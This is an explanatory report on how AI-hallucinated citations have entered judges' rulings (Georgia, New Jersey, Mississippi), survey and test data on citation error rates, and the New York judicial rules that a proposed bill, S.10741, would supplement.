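Filing an appeal does not usually stop the winner from enforcing the ruling. That hardly matters to a tenant who is trying to recover a deposit, but a tenant facing eviction could lose her home before any appeals judge looked up the case the ruling cited, unless she obtained a stay, an order that puts enforcement on hold.

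The Court of Appeals is unlikely to hear a further appeal. In 2025 it granted 32 of the 583 motions for permission to appeal that it decided. Cases with full briefing and argument took an average of 13.4 months from the notice of appeal, or the grant of permission, to the decision.

In a criminal case, the defendant can appeal the conviction and can later ask the trial court to vacate it on grounds that include misrepresentation or fraud by the court or the prosecutor. That might cover a judge who knowingly relied on invented law, but probably not one who recklessly signed a clerk's draft. The Court of Appeals grants permission to appeal even less often in criminal cases than in civil ones. In 2025 its judges granted 32 of the 1,296 criminal applications they decided.

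## How has invented law got into judges' rulings?

In the best-documented American cases, the false law came from someone who prepared text for the judge. A lawyer apparently drafted the order in a Georgia divorce, an intern researched an opinion for a federal judge in New Jersey, and a law clerk worked on an order for a federal judge in Mississippi. An Oklahoma judge has admitted issuing fictitious citations, but it is unclear who put them in the ruling.

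The Mississippi case had the most serious consequences. In October 2026, less than a month before Hinchey introduced her bill, a federal appeals court cancelled Judge Henry Wingate's order blocking a state law and took the case away from him.

### A lawyer's draft in Georgia

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a wife asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not given her proper notice of the case. The judge refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have written the order.

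On appeal, the wife pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. The husband's lawyer responded with a brief that cited more fictitious cases, including one to support a request for legal fees. On June 30, 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500, but imposed no penalty on the judge. It suspected that the lawyer had used generative AI.

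Judges can easily miss a fake case in a proposed order. By the time the order arrives, the judge has often decided who should win, and may read it mainly to check that it matches that decision. The citations can then look like a formality, even though they are the only reasons the losing side will see.

In S.10741's terms, the Georgia judge adopted fabricated authority, and it was probably material because the order relied on it. But signing a lawyer's draft does not in itself show that the judge was reckless.

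### An intern's research in New Jersey

On the day of the Georgia decision, the chambers of Judge Julien Neals in Newark released an opinion in a suit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, quoted words that do not appear in them, and attributed statements to the litigants that they had not made.

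Misreporting the outcome of a real case can do as much damage as citing an invented one. If an opinion says that another court allowed a similar lawsuit to proceed when that court dismissed it, the earlier case seems to support the opposite of what it decided.

The published descriptions of Neals's opinion mention misstated outcomes and fake quotations, but no wholly invented case. A similar ruling in New York would fall under the wider definition of "fabricated", but perhaps not under the Queens Daily Eagle's narrower description. Excluding such a ruling would be odd, because Neals's case is one of the two federal cases most often used to explain why New York needs the bill.

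On July 22, the defendants' lawyers wrote to Neals about the errors. He took the opinion off the public docket, the court's list of the filings and orders in a case. According to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*, he withdrew it on the same day that Wingate withdrew his order in an unrelated case in Mississippi.

Neals gave his full explanation three months later, after Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about the role of AI. In a letter to the head of the office that administers the federal courts, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers prohibited generative AI for legal research and drafting, and the intern's law school had a similar ban. Chambers then released the draft by mistake,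 before it had been through the usual reviews and citation checks.

Neals has since put the spoken ban in chambers in writing. A written ban makes it easier to prove that staff knew the rule, but it might not have stopped an intern who was already breaking the law school's policy. The skipped review would have been better protection, because a clerk who looked up the quotations would have found they were false without needing to know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

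Neals also called the episode "unforeseeable", which is hard to reconcile with the ban, since he presumably prohibited these tools because he could foresee trouble with them. Still, the ban and the review system both support his defense. A New York judge who gave the same account would probably avoid a finding of recklessness if the Commission believed it.

His claim that the quick withdrawal avoided "any irreparable harm" deserves more caution. The opinion had been public for 22 days when the defense lawyers wrote to him, long enough for other lawyers to read and use it. The footnote he quotes from the final version discloses only that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", without mentioning that the draft contained made-up quotations.

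### The Mississippi order of July 20, 2025

Wingate's case concerns House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and universities. The law bars these institutions from requiring diversity training or keeping offices and courses that promote concepts it lists (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). A school that repeatedly breaks it can lose state money. A group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organizations sued in June 2025.

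On July 20 Wingate, a federal judge for almost 40 years, granted a temporary restraining order that blocked the state from enforcing the law. This kind of emergency order keeps things as they are for a short time, until the judge can consider the dispute more fully.

*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) summarises the errors the appeals court found in the order. The order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organizations that had never been part of the case. It stated, without evidence, that three colleges or universities had already cancelled DEI programs because of the law. It also cited declarations (written statements made under penalty of perjury) from four people who "may not even exist".

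The 11 false plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association and a student group at Jackson State University, according to Arrington. These are real organizations, so the list would have looked plausible to someone who didn't know the case. The lawyers on both sides could not have believed it, because they knew whom they represented.

The order also misquoted the law it was blocking, House Bill 1193. It attributed to the law four phrases that appear nowhere in the text, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". This was a serious mistake because the lawsuit was about what the law's wording meant, whether it was too vague, and how much speech it restricted.

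The bill covers invented law but not invented facts, so for a New York judge the misquoted statute would matter more than the imaginary plaintiffs.

### The replacement that still cited a fake case

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on July 22, in a motion asking Wingate to clarify the order. The court then removed the order from the docket and replaced it with a corrected version. The new version kept the original date, July 20, and did not explain what had gone wrong.

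The state asked Wingate to restore the original, arguing that an appeals court would need a complete record of every order in the case, News From The States reports. Wingate refused on August 1. He called the errors "clerical" and relied on a federal rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

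Judges normally use that rule for slips such as a wrong date or an arithmetic error. Applying it to four witnesses whom nobody can find is a stretch. A New York judge might try the same argument under the bill's exception for clerical errors, but would still have to show that the errors did not matter.

The corrected order cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia. News From The States reports that the news organization Mississippi Today could not find the case. The appeals court later confirmed that it does not exist.

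The name was convincing. In the 1960s and 1970s, the same court decided a series of real school desegregation cases called *Brewer v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, and a lawyer who half remembered them might not have questioned *Cousins*. Anyone who tried to open the case would have seen at once that it did not exist.

This second failure is harder to excuse than the first. Wingate may have had no particular reason to distrust the original order when chambers released it. By the time of the replacement, the state had told him that the original contained made-up names and quotations, which was a specific warning to check everything else in it, including the citations. If a New York judge did the same thing, the replacement would be much stronger evidence of recklessness than the original. The Commission would still need to show that the fake case was material, which depends on how much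 the order's reasoning relied on *Cousins*.

### Wingate's explanation

Like Neals, Wingate explained himself in October after Grassley asked about AI. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine that writes answers from the web pages it finds. The clerk used it "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Chambers then posted that early draft, which had never gone through the normal review, instead of a finished order. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight".

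He also defended his handling of the docket. He wrote that court staff had recorded on July 23 that the original order had been replaced, and that he had removed it so that nobody, particularly people without lawyers, would cite it by mistake. That concern is reasonable, but he could have met it by leaving the order in place, clearly marked as withdrawn, which would also have let the public see what he had withdrawn and why.

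He said he had used "clerical" to mean that staff had failed to confirm certain information and that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. This is an unusual meaning of the word, and it does not fit the false quotations from the statute very well.

The letter also leaves two things unexplained. A tool that only summarised the docket should not have produced a nonexistent 1974 appeals case unless a filing had already cited it. Posting the wrong draft might explain the first order, but not the second, which the court issued after it knew about the errors. The letter never mentions *Cousins*, although Mississippi Today had questioned the citation three months earlier.

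Wingate's new safeguards are more convincing. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft before it reaches him, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Because a clerk cannot print a case that does not exist, the printing rule would have exposed *Cousins* even if everyone in chambers had thought the case was real.

Wingate's and Neals's letters are dated one day apart and share several sentences almost word for word, including the statement that each ruling "was a draft that should have never been docketed". The judges, or somebody advising them, probably worked from the same text. This doesn't make either account false, but the two letters can't be treated as fully independent evidence that drafts are often docketed by accident.

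If staff accidentally post a draft that the judge has never read or approved, it is hard to argue under a law like S.10741 that the judge knowingly or recklessly used the false authority in it. The judge might have managed staff poorly, but the bill doesn't punish that. The two best-known cases behind the bill could therefore fall outside it, going by the judges' accounts of their first rulings.

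An investigator would have reason to test that defense. The Washington Times reports that both judges signed the final rulings, and Arrington writes that Wingate signed the order of July 20. Neither letter explains how an unreviewed draft was issued as a final decision. Drafts, emails and the court's filing-system records might show whether the judge saw the document before it was issued.

### The Fifth Circuit's decision

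On August 18, 2025, Wingate replaced his emergency order with a preliminary injunction, which usually lasts until the judge decides the case. He wrote that the challenged parts of the law were "unconstitutionally vague" and threatened academic freedom, according to the Mississippi Free Press article *Mississippi’s Ban on Diversity Programs in Public Schools Will Remain Blocked*. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

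A year later, on August 21, 2026, the Fifth Circuit's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether the case should move, News From The States reports. At the argument in New Orleans, the state asked for a new judge. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one appeals judge asked whether they could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision.

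That assurance would have been very difficult to give. A judge's written reasons are the main evidence of why the judge decided a case, and in July some of those reasons were false. The August injunction was a separate order, but it came from the same judge in the same case less than a month later.

On October 22, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, No. 25-60496, the court vacated the injunction and told the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion found "extraordinarily grave errors" and called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". It criticised the invented parties, facts and quotations in the first July order, and the nonexistent case in the second.

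The panel also wrote that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, so it is difficult to know how much the fabrications contributed to the result. The panel might have vacated the injunction for his legal reasoning alone, as appeals courts often do. The fabrications probably did more to persuade it that the case should go to another judge.

The Fifth Circuit rarely reassigns a case to a new judge, and it has two tests for doing so. Under the stricter test, the court considers whether the original judge would struggle to put earlier views aside, whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the change would waste too much work. Under the other, it asks whether an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. Arrington reports that the panel applied both tests and found that the case met both.

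Smith went further and accused the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of manipulating the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. The known facts about the July errors do not establish that. The imaginary plaintiffs are good evidence that nobody checked the order, but very little evidence of the judge's politics. The accusation has to rest mainly on the panel's view of how Wingate handled the precedents, and judges with different outlooks often disagree about that.

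Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined Smith's opinion in full. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only its last paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case. She added in a three-sentence concurrence that the next judge should make sure teachers remain free to teach students not to discriminate, as federal employment law requires. All three judges agreed that Wingate should be taken off the case, but only two endorsed the harsh description of his work.

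The panel took this case away from Wingate but imposed no sanction and left the rest of his work unaffected. A published opinion that accuses a judge of "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications" is still a severe embarrassment for him.

The panel also did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional. It left that question to the new judge and gave ten pages of instructions on how to read the law and which precedents to apply. The plaintiffs can ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case.

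In the meantime, the parts of the law that Wingate had blocked can take effect (Bates, 2026, *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal*). The teachers and students who sued did nothing to cause the errors in the July orders. Yet they have lost the protection they had won and must ask a new judge for it, more than a year after they first went to court. False law in a ruling can therefore hurt the winning side too, because it makes the ruling easier to attack.

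Wingate had removed the original order from public view, and the appeals panel had a copy only because the state's lawyers had attached one to a later motion. Smith wrote that the court was "grateful" for this. Without that copy, the judges would have found it much harder to compare the original order with its replacement.

### Oklahoma, and the cases nobody has found

The Queens Daily Eagle reports in a single sentence that an Oklahoma judge admitted to issuing fictitious citations generated by AI. It does not name the judge or the case. The admission makes it fairly certain that this happened, but leaves unclear whether the judge, a clerk or a lawyer used the AI, who discovered the problem, and what happened to the people in the case.

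Reuters has counted at least three American cases in which judges acknowledged AI fabrications in their rulings, according to Bot Mutiny. The judges could be Wingate, Neals and the Oklahoma judge, though Bot Mutiny doesn't list the cases. The count would leave out any judge who signed a ruling containing a lawyer's false citations and never commented on them.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, most of them in papers filed by litigants and lawyers. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in August 2025 only four of the database's nearly 250 cases involved judges' rulings. Two were the federal cases, one came from a Georgia state court and was presumably *Shahid*, and one came from India. Charlotin also knew of others in Latin America.

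These numbers are too old and incomplete to show how common the problem is now. They include only errors that somebody noticed, recognized as a likely product of AI, and made public. Each of those steps is easier in some cases than in others. In New Jersey and Mississippi, lawyers for a company and a state government pointed out the errors, and they had the time and money to read a ruling line by line.

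Even a party's own lawyers may not catch every error. The state's lawyers could spot most of the errors the state reported in July without any research, such as the wrong parties and the wrong statutory wording. The fake *Cousins* case stayed in the corrected order, and a news organization drew public attention to it, but reporters rarely look up a ruling's citations.

If neither side in a minor dispute has a lawyer, there may be nobody to recognize a false citation, and the winner has little reason to look for one.

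### Three ways in

The most direct route is for a judge to use a chatbot and copy its false law into a ruling. The judge makes every decision in that process, so this should be the easiest kind of case to investigate. None of the three cases with a known history happened this way. The Oklahoma case may have, but the judge's reported admission doesn't establish that.

False law can also come from the judge's staff, as it did for Neals and Wingate. Neals had banned AI tools and Wingate's letter mentions no earlier rule for his staff, but the results were much the same. (The Washington Times says that Wingate had no rules on generative AI, but his letter says this only about litigants' use of it.) A judge usually can't tell from a polished draft whether a clerk used AI, so a ban protects the ruling only if someone also checks the citations.

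In the Georgia case, the false law came from an order drafted by one party's lawyer, and the judge adopted it. A ban on AI in chambers could not have prevented this, because the lawyer drafted the order elsewhere. The opposing side has the best chance of stopping such an error if it sees the proposed order before the judge signs it and knows how to look up the cases.

The routes can overlap. A lawyer's chatbot might invent a case, the lawyer might cite it in a brief, and a clerk might copy it into a draft because it supports the argument. The judge would then sign a ruling that cites an invented case, even though nobody in chambers had used AI. Wingate's rule about printing every case would catch this as easily as a clerk's own mistake, since it doesn't depend on anyone admitting where the citation came from. Printing would help less in a case like Neals's, where the decisions were real but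 the quotations were not, because someone would have to read the decisions to find that out.

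## How often do judges use AI, and how often does it invent law?

About six in ten federal judges who answered a recent survey had used AI in their work, but fewer than one in four used it every week. How often AI invents law depends heavily on the tool. In tests published in 2026, some models almost never made up citations, while a ChatGPT model from late 2025 made up about one in fifteen.

### What federal judges reported

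In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University emailed a short survey to 502 federal judges picked at random from 1,738. They sampled bankruptcy, magistrate, trial and appeals judges in proportion to their numbers. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that 112 judges replied, or 22.3%. Only six of them were appeals judges, too few to draw conclusions about that group.

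The survey asked how often each judge used any of 12 AI tools at work, including ChatGPT and Westlaw's AI features. The table is based on the tool each judge used most.

| How often the judge used AI at work | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

The widely reported figure of "over 60%" is the sum of the first three rows, so it includes judges who had hardly used AI. When the judges were later asked what they used AI for, 51% said they didn't use it in their work. Fifteen of those judges had just reported using one of the tools, seven of them "rarely", so some may not have thought occasional use worth mentioning.

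Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only two judges said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, but using it for research can also put false law into a ruling, as it did in Judge Neals's chambers.

Judges reported somewhat more AI research by their staff (39.8%) than by themselves. The true figure may be higher, because several judges wrote that they didn't know what their staff did. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI memo cited were fake.

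A third of the judges allowed their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. But some judges who "prohibited" AI still let clerks use it for research on Westlaw, and some who permitted it banned it from drafting. About 61% said the court administration had offered them no AI training, or that they weren't sure whether it had.

### Does this apply to New York's judges?

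The survey gives only a rough estimate of AI use, even among federal judges. The researchers put the margin of error at about nine percentage points, but that assumes that the judges who replied were like those who didn't. The true share of AI users in the sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever used AI, to 91%, if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but judges interested in AI may well have been more willing to reply.

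Judges may also have understated their use of AI. The survey went out less than two months after Neals and Wingate had explained their withdrawn rulings to the Senate. One judge wrote that they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations. Judges who feel that strongly may be reluctant to admit using AI, even in confidence.

The researchers worked with the New York City Bar Association but surveyed no state judges. AI use in New York's courts could be higher or lower than among the federal judges surveyed. Many town and village justices have no law clerk to do their research, which makes a chatbot more tempting. But New York's court employees must take a course before they use AI tools, and most of the federal judges knew of no such training. The survey makes it likely that some New York judges and clerks use AI, but it doesn't show what percentage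 do.

### The cases that came to light

Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases grew from nearly 250 entries in August 2025 to 1,455 on May 17, 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 by November 23.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if the court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes an exception for some decisions where somebody alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgment call. He also warns that he does not track every fake citation. In many of the cases, the court issued only a warning and no penalty.

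The total can only go up because old cases stay in it, but the number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Some of that drop may disappear as Charlotin finds more of the recent decisions. He credits mainly better AI models, though penalties for lawyers might also have contributed. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he says.

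Most of the American entries involve people without lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. About 20 involved others, including judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses.

Those 20 include entries about people other than judges, and may omit some judges' rulings because Vaquill put any entry that named both a lawyer and a judge in the lawyers' group. In August 2025, four of the entries concerned judges' rulings, The Washington Times reported. If judges' share were the same today, there would be about 37 such entries worldwide. That estimate may be too high, because the many new entries from litigants may have made judges' share much smaller.

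### Why the true number is higher

The database contains only errors that somebody caught, and busy judges may not catch many. One judge in the Northwestern survey reported having 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time and said that invented cases in lawyers' papers would probably go unnoticed unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out. An invented case that the opposing lawyer misses can end up in the ruling, and only the people who already missed it are likely to check it there.

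Errors in state courts may be especially easy to miss. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported that the database held about 720 American cases from federal courts and 340 from state courts. State courts hear far more lawsuits than federal courts do, so the imbalance probably has more to do with how easy federal decisions are to search than with how careful the lawyers are. If a small New York court cited a fake case in an eviction order, the error could easily never appear online.

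Judges' own errors are harder still to count, because Charlotin's main rule concerns what a party relied on. When a judge makes the mistake, there may be no later decision that discusses it, and the judge may replace the ruling without explanation, as Wingate did at first. A low count of judges' rulings is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare.

### How often AI invents a citation

Laboratory tests avoid this problem because researchers can check every citation a model produces. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents. They modelled the requests on filings that had got people into trouble with courts. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

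A citation counted as hallucinated if it led to no real case, or if it gave one case's name with another's reference. Early models hallucinated citations about 25% of the time. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested. The difference between those two rates is too large to be explained by chance.

All eight models had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so the test is a fair guide to what an intern or an unrepresented litigant might have used at the time. It is a poorer guide to the end of 2026, because OpenAI has since released newer models. The newer models in the test gave more citations per document than the oldest ones and cited less famous cases, so checking their citations takes more work even if the error rate stays the same.

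*NitiBench+* (2026), a November test of 33 models on Thai law, is more encouraging. The best models almost never invented a citation, even when they had to answer from memory. GLM 5.3 Flash, a weaker model, invented 14.9% of its citations, and a version with extra legal training still invented 11.1%. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented few or no citations. The models that still invented many rarely or never used the tool.

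Thai statutes are an easier test than American case law, because citing a statute requires only the right law and section number, while an American judge may need one obscure decision out of millions. The results still fit Charlotin's view that better models explain the fall in new cases. They also suggest that a judge should worry more about whether a chatbot looked anything up than about its brand.

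An incomplete database can also greatly inflate the measured rate of invented citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes checking the same AI-written text against two versions of a national registry of court decisions, built ten weeks apart. Between 15% and 21% of the citations appeared to be invented when checked against the first version, but only 0.1% to 1.1% when checked against the second. Most of the supposed inventions were therefore real decisions missing from the first version. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by using Westlaw as well as a free database. The Commission would need to be just as careful before accusing a judge of citing a nonexistent case.

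The judges in the Northwestern survey used Westlaw's AI features more than ChatGPT (38.4% against 28.6%), so the error rates of specialist legal tools matter. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Those products have changed since, and a rate per question can't be compared directly with a rate per citation. But Vaquill describes an April 2026 case in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

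### Real cases, wrongly described

Misdescribed cases are also common, though invented ones get most of the attention. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir 2026) found that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. The two problems often occur in the same matter. For example, Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists seven misrepresentations of case law as well as the fabrications.

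Demir also tested how models behave when the right answer isn't available. The models read passages from real court opinions, each with the description of a cited case removed, and picked the missing description from a list. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the right description in the list with one from another case. All the models could answer "none of these", but the six chatbot-style models chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those passages.

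These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and they couldn't look up the case. A stronger model with a legal database should do better. The weakness is still worrying for legal research, because sometimes no case supports the point a judge or lawyer wants to make.

Misdescribed cases are generally harder to catch than invented ones, because somebody has to read the decision. They are harder for software to catch too. Liu and colleagues planted errors in passages from briefs written before ChatGPT existed, and asked AI models with search tools to find them. All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but the weaker models found only about half of the altered quotations and misstated holdings.

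GPT-5 did much better, finding 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings. It found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, largely because free databases often leave page numbers out. Wrong page numbers seldom matter much, but GPT-5 also missed about one in six of the misstated holdings, an error that can decide a case.

GPT-5 also raised many false alarms, since only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Anthropic's Claude Code was correct in 76.1% of its flags but missed more than a third of the errors. A judge could reasonably use such a tool as an extra check, but someone in chambers would still have to read the important cases.

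### The odds for a single ruling

A small error rate per citation can become a large risk for a whole ruling. Suppose a clerk has a chatbot draft a ruling with ten citations, and nobody checks them. Assume each citation has a 6.57% chance of being false, the rate for GPT-5.1, and that one error doesn't make another more likely.

Each citation then has a 93.43% chance of being real. The chance that all ten are real is 0.9343¹⁰, or about 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of at least one fake. For an error rate *p* and *n* unchecked citations, the chance of at least one fake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

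| Error rate per citation | 5 unchecked | 10 unchecked | 20 unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 29% | 49% | 74% |
| 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-2024) | 6% | 12% | 22% |
| 0.1% (assumed, for a very good tool) | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

The table covers only invented cases and mismatched names, so the chance of some false statement of law would be higher. But real errors probably cluster. A model with little information on a topic may invent four cases in one draft and none in the next. At the same average error rate, clustering concentrates the fakes in fewer rulings.

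These odds also affect whether a judge was reckless. A judge who knowingly signs an unchecked draft with a 49% chance of containing a fake case is taking a serious risk. If the chance is 1%, the judge can much more easily argue that the risk was small. Better tools could therefore make it harder to discipline judges whose rulings still contain invented law.

Checking helps at any error rate. If a clerk caught four out of five fakes in the first example, the chance that any remained would fall from 49% to about 12%.

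Mostly accurate citations are not good enough for a legal document. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations. The lawyer told the judges that 90% of the citations were accurate, but they still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the hallucinations. If 90% of citations are accurate, a ruling with ten unchecked citations would have a 65% chance of containing at least one fake.

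## Which rules already bind New York judges, and what would the bill add?

New York judges must already know the law, supervise their staff and check whatever AI writes for them. The Commission could probably discipline a judge under those rules for knowingly or recklessly relying on an invented case. S.10741 would mainly put into statute a prohibition that judges now have to infer from general rules.

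### The court system's AI policy

The New York State Unified Court System announced its first policy on AI in an October 10 press release, *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025). Joseph Zayas, who manages the courts, had set up an advisory committee in April 2024 to study AI. The committee drafted the policy and reprinted it in the court system's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025).

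The policy applies to all judges and employees of the court system. It governs everything they do on court-owned devices and any court work they do on their own, so a clerk who drafts a ruling on a personal laptop must follow it. The policy does not mention town and village justices, whom local governments employ. It is less clear how the training requirement works for them.

Judges and staff may use only the AI products on an approved list. The first version included two general chatbots, the free version of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which runs inside the court system's own Microsoft account. Lebovits reports that the court system removed ChatGPT from the list in May 2026 and blocked it on court devices. This does more to protect confidential information than to prevent fabricated citations, because Copilot Chat also runs on a language model and can invent cases.

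Before using any of these tools for court work, a judge or employee must take three courses, on the foundations of AI, generative AI and sensitive information. Further training follows. Nobody may enter confidential information into a public chatbot, and under the policy's broad definition, that includes party names and docket numbers. The ban also covers any document filed in court, even a public one, because a judge might later seal the case.

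The accuracy rule, which matters most for fabricated authority, requires anyone who produces a document with generative AI to review it thoroughly and correct it. The policy also describes general-purpose chatbots as "not suitable for legal writing and legal research", but this statement is in an explanatory section and is not repeated in the list of binding restrictions. A clerk who asks Copilot Chat for cases and then looks them all up has ignored the advice but has probably not broken a rule.

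New York judges don't yet have an approved AI tool designed for legal research. Lebovits writes that judges in 47 states have Westlaw's CoCounsel and that New York's do not, although the court system is reviewing such products. Judges may not use one for court work until the court system approves it, even if they pay for it themselves. They have a chatbot on their computers, but the policy discourages them from using that kind of chatbot for research. They can still look up cases in an ordinary database.

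The policy has no penalties of its own, but it may help investigators. According to Lebovits, Microsoft logs what users ask Copilot Chat and what it answers, and court administrators may retrieve the log for disciplinary purposes. If a ruling cited a fake case, the log could show whether someone in chambers had asked the chatbot for it. Administrators would have no record of what a clerk typed into ChatGPT on a personal phone.

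### What the advisory committee recommends

The New York State Unified Court System released its AI advisory committee's annual report, dated December 2025, on January 8, 2026, and announced it in *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). The report's last appendix advises judges and their staff on the ethics of using AI.

Under that advice, judges may use approved tools to help with drafting and research but remain solely responsible for what they sign. They must verify any authority that AI supplies against a reliable source. They also may not rely on an AI tool, as the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* did, to confirm that a case exists, a quotation is accurate or a description of a decision is right.

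The main report is less strict and lists "citation checking" among the tasks that may benefit from AI. The two passages are compatible if AI is only an extra check and a person still opens the case, but a clerk who read only the main report could easily miss that condition.

The committee also advises judges not to use AI to investigate facts or add to the evidence. The conduct rules let a judge consult an outside legal expert only after telling the parties and giving them a chance to respond. Lebovits doubts that a chatbot could qualify under this rule, which refers to a person. He thinks a judge may ask AI for help with research or a draft but must evaluate the evidence and the law independently.

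None of this advice is binding. The committee has no power to set ethical standards, and it wrote the appendix without the Advisory Committee on Judicial Ethics, a separate body that answers judges' questions about their duties. The Judiciary Law presumes that a judge who follows one of that body's opinions has acted properly, but by December 2025 the body had issued no formal opinion on AI.

The AI committee acknowledged that it could therefore offer judges "only limited ethical guidance" and said it hoped to propose more formal guidelines in the coming year. In August 2026, Lebovits still described the appendix as general considerations.

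In the report's conclusion, the committee wrote that it is "reckless" to use AI tools without a basic understanding of how they work. It used the word in its everyday sense, a year before Hinchey introduced her bill, but a judge who had read the report would struggle to claim in a disciplinary case that the risk was obscure.

### The duties in the conduct rules

The Rules Governing Judicial Conduct, usually known as Part 100, bind New York judges. The rules do not mention AI, but several apply to a ruling that contains invented law.

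Rule 100.3(B)(1) requires judges to be faithful to the law and to maintain professional competence in it. A judge who rules against a tenant because of a deadline in a fabricated case has not been faithful to the law, regardless of who fabricated the case. The AI committee reads the same rule as requiring judges to know enough about AI to supervise its use.

Rule 100.3(B)(7) requires judges to decide cases "promptly, efficiently and fairly". It is the main source of the duty of diligence, but it is also why judges take shortcuts. A judge with a crowded calendar who rereads every decision cited in every draft will delay other cases.

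Under Rule 100.3(C)(2), judges must require their staff to meet the same standards of fidelity and diligence that apply to judges. Because the rule covers how a judge runs the office, the Commission can use it to discipline a judge who never asked how the clerks did their research. S.10741 would require proof that the judge was reckless about the fake authority itself.

Finally, Rule 100.2(A) requires judges to act in a way that promotes public confidence in the courts. The rule is broad enough to cover almost any embarrassing ruling, so it gives judges little guidance on what it prohibits.

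Under Part 100's preamble, not every breach of these rules should lead to discipline. The decision should depend on how serious the breach was, whether it was part of a pattern and how it affected others. The bill's list of factors largely overlaps with this one but is more detailed.

### When a legal mistake becomes misconduct

The Commission leaves ordinary legal errors to the appeals courts, but a judge cannot escape discipline just by calling the conduct a legal error. *Matter of Reeves* (1984) concerned a Family Court judge who repeatedly failed to advise people of their rights. The Court of Appeals held that the same act can be both a legal error and misconduct. The Commission could act on the pattern even though an appeal could have corrected each mistake.

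The Court of Appeals went further in *Matter of Feinberg* (2005), when it removed Michael Feinberg as Brooklyn's surrogate, the judge in charge of wills and estates. Over several years, Feinberg had approved large legal fees for a friend without the sworn statements of work that a statute required. He said he hadn't known about the requirement, but the court reasoned that a judge who consistently disregards the basic statutes of the office is not competent in the law.

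Both cases involved repeated failures, and Feinberg's also involved favoritism. Neither establishes that one fake citation is misconduct. A judge who signed a single bad draft could fairly argue that both decisions concerned much worse conduct.

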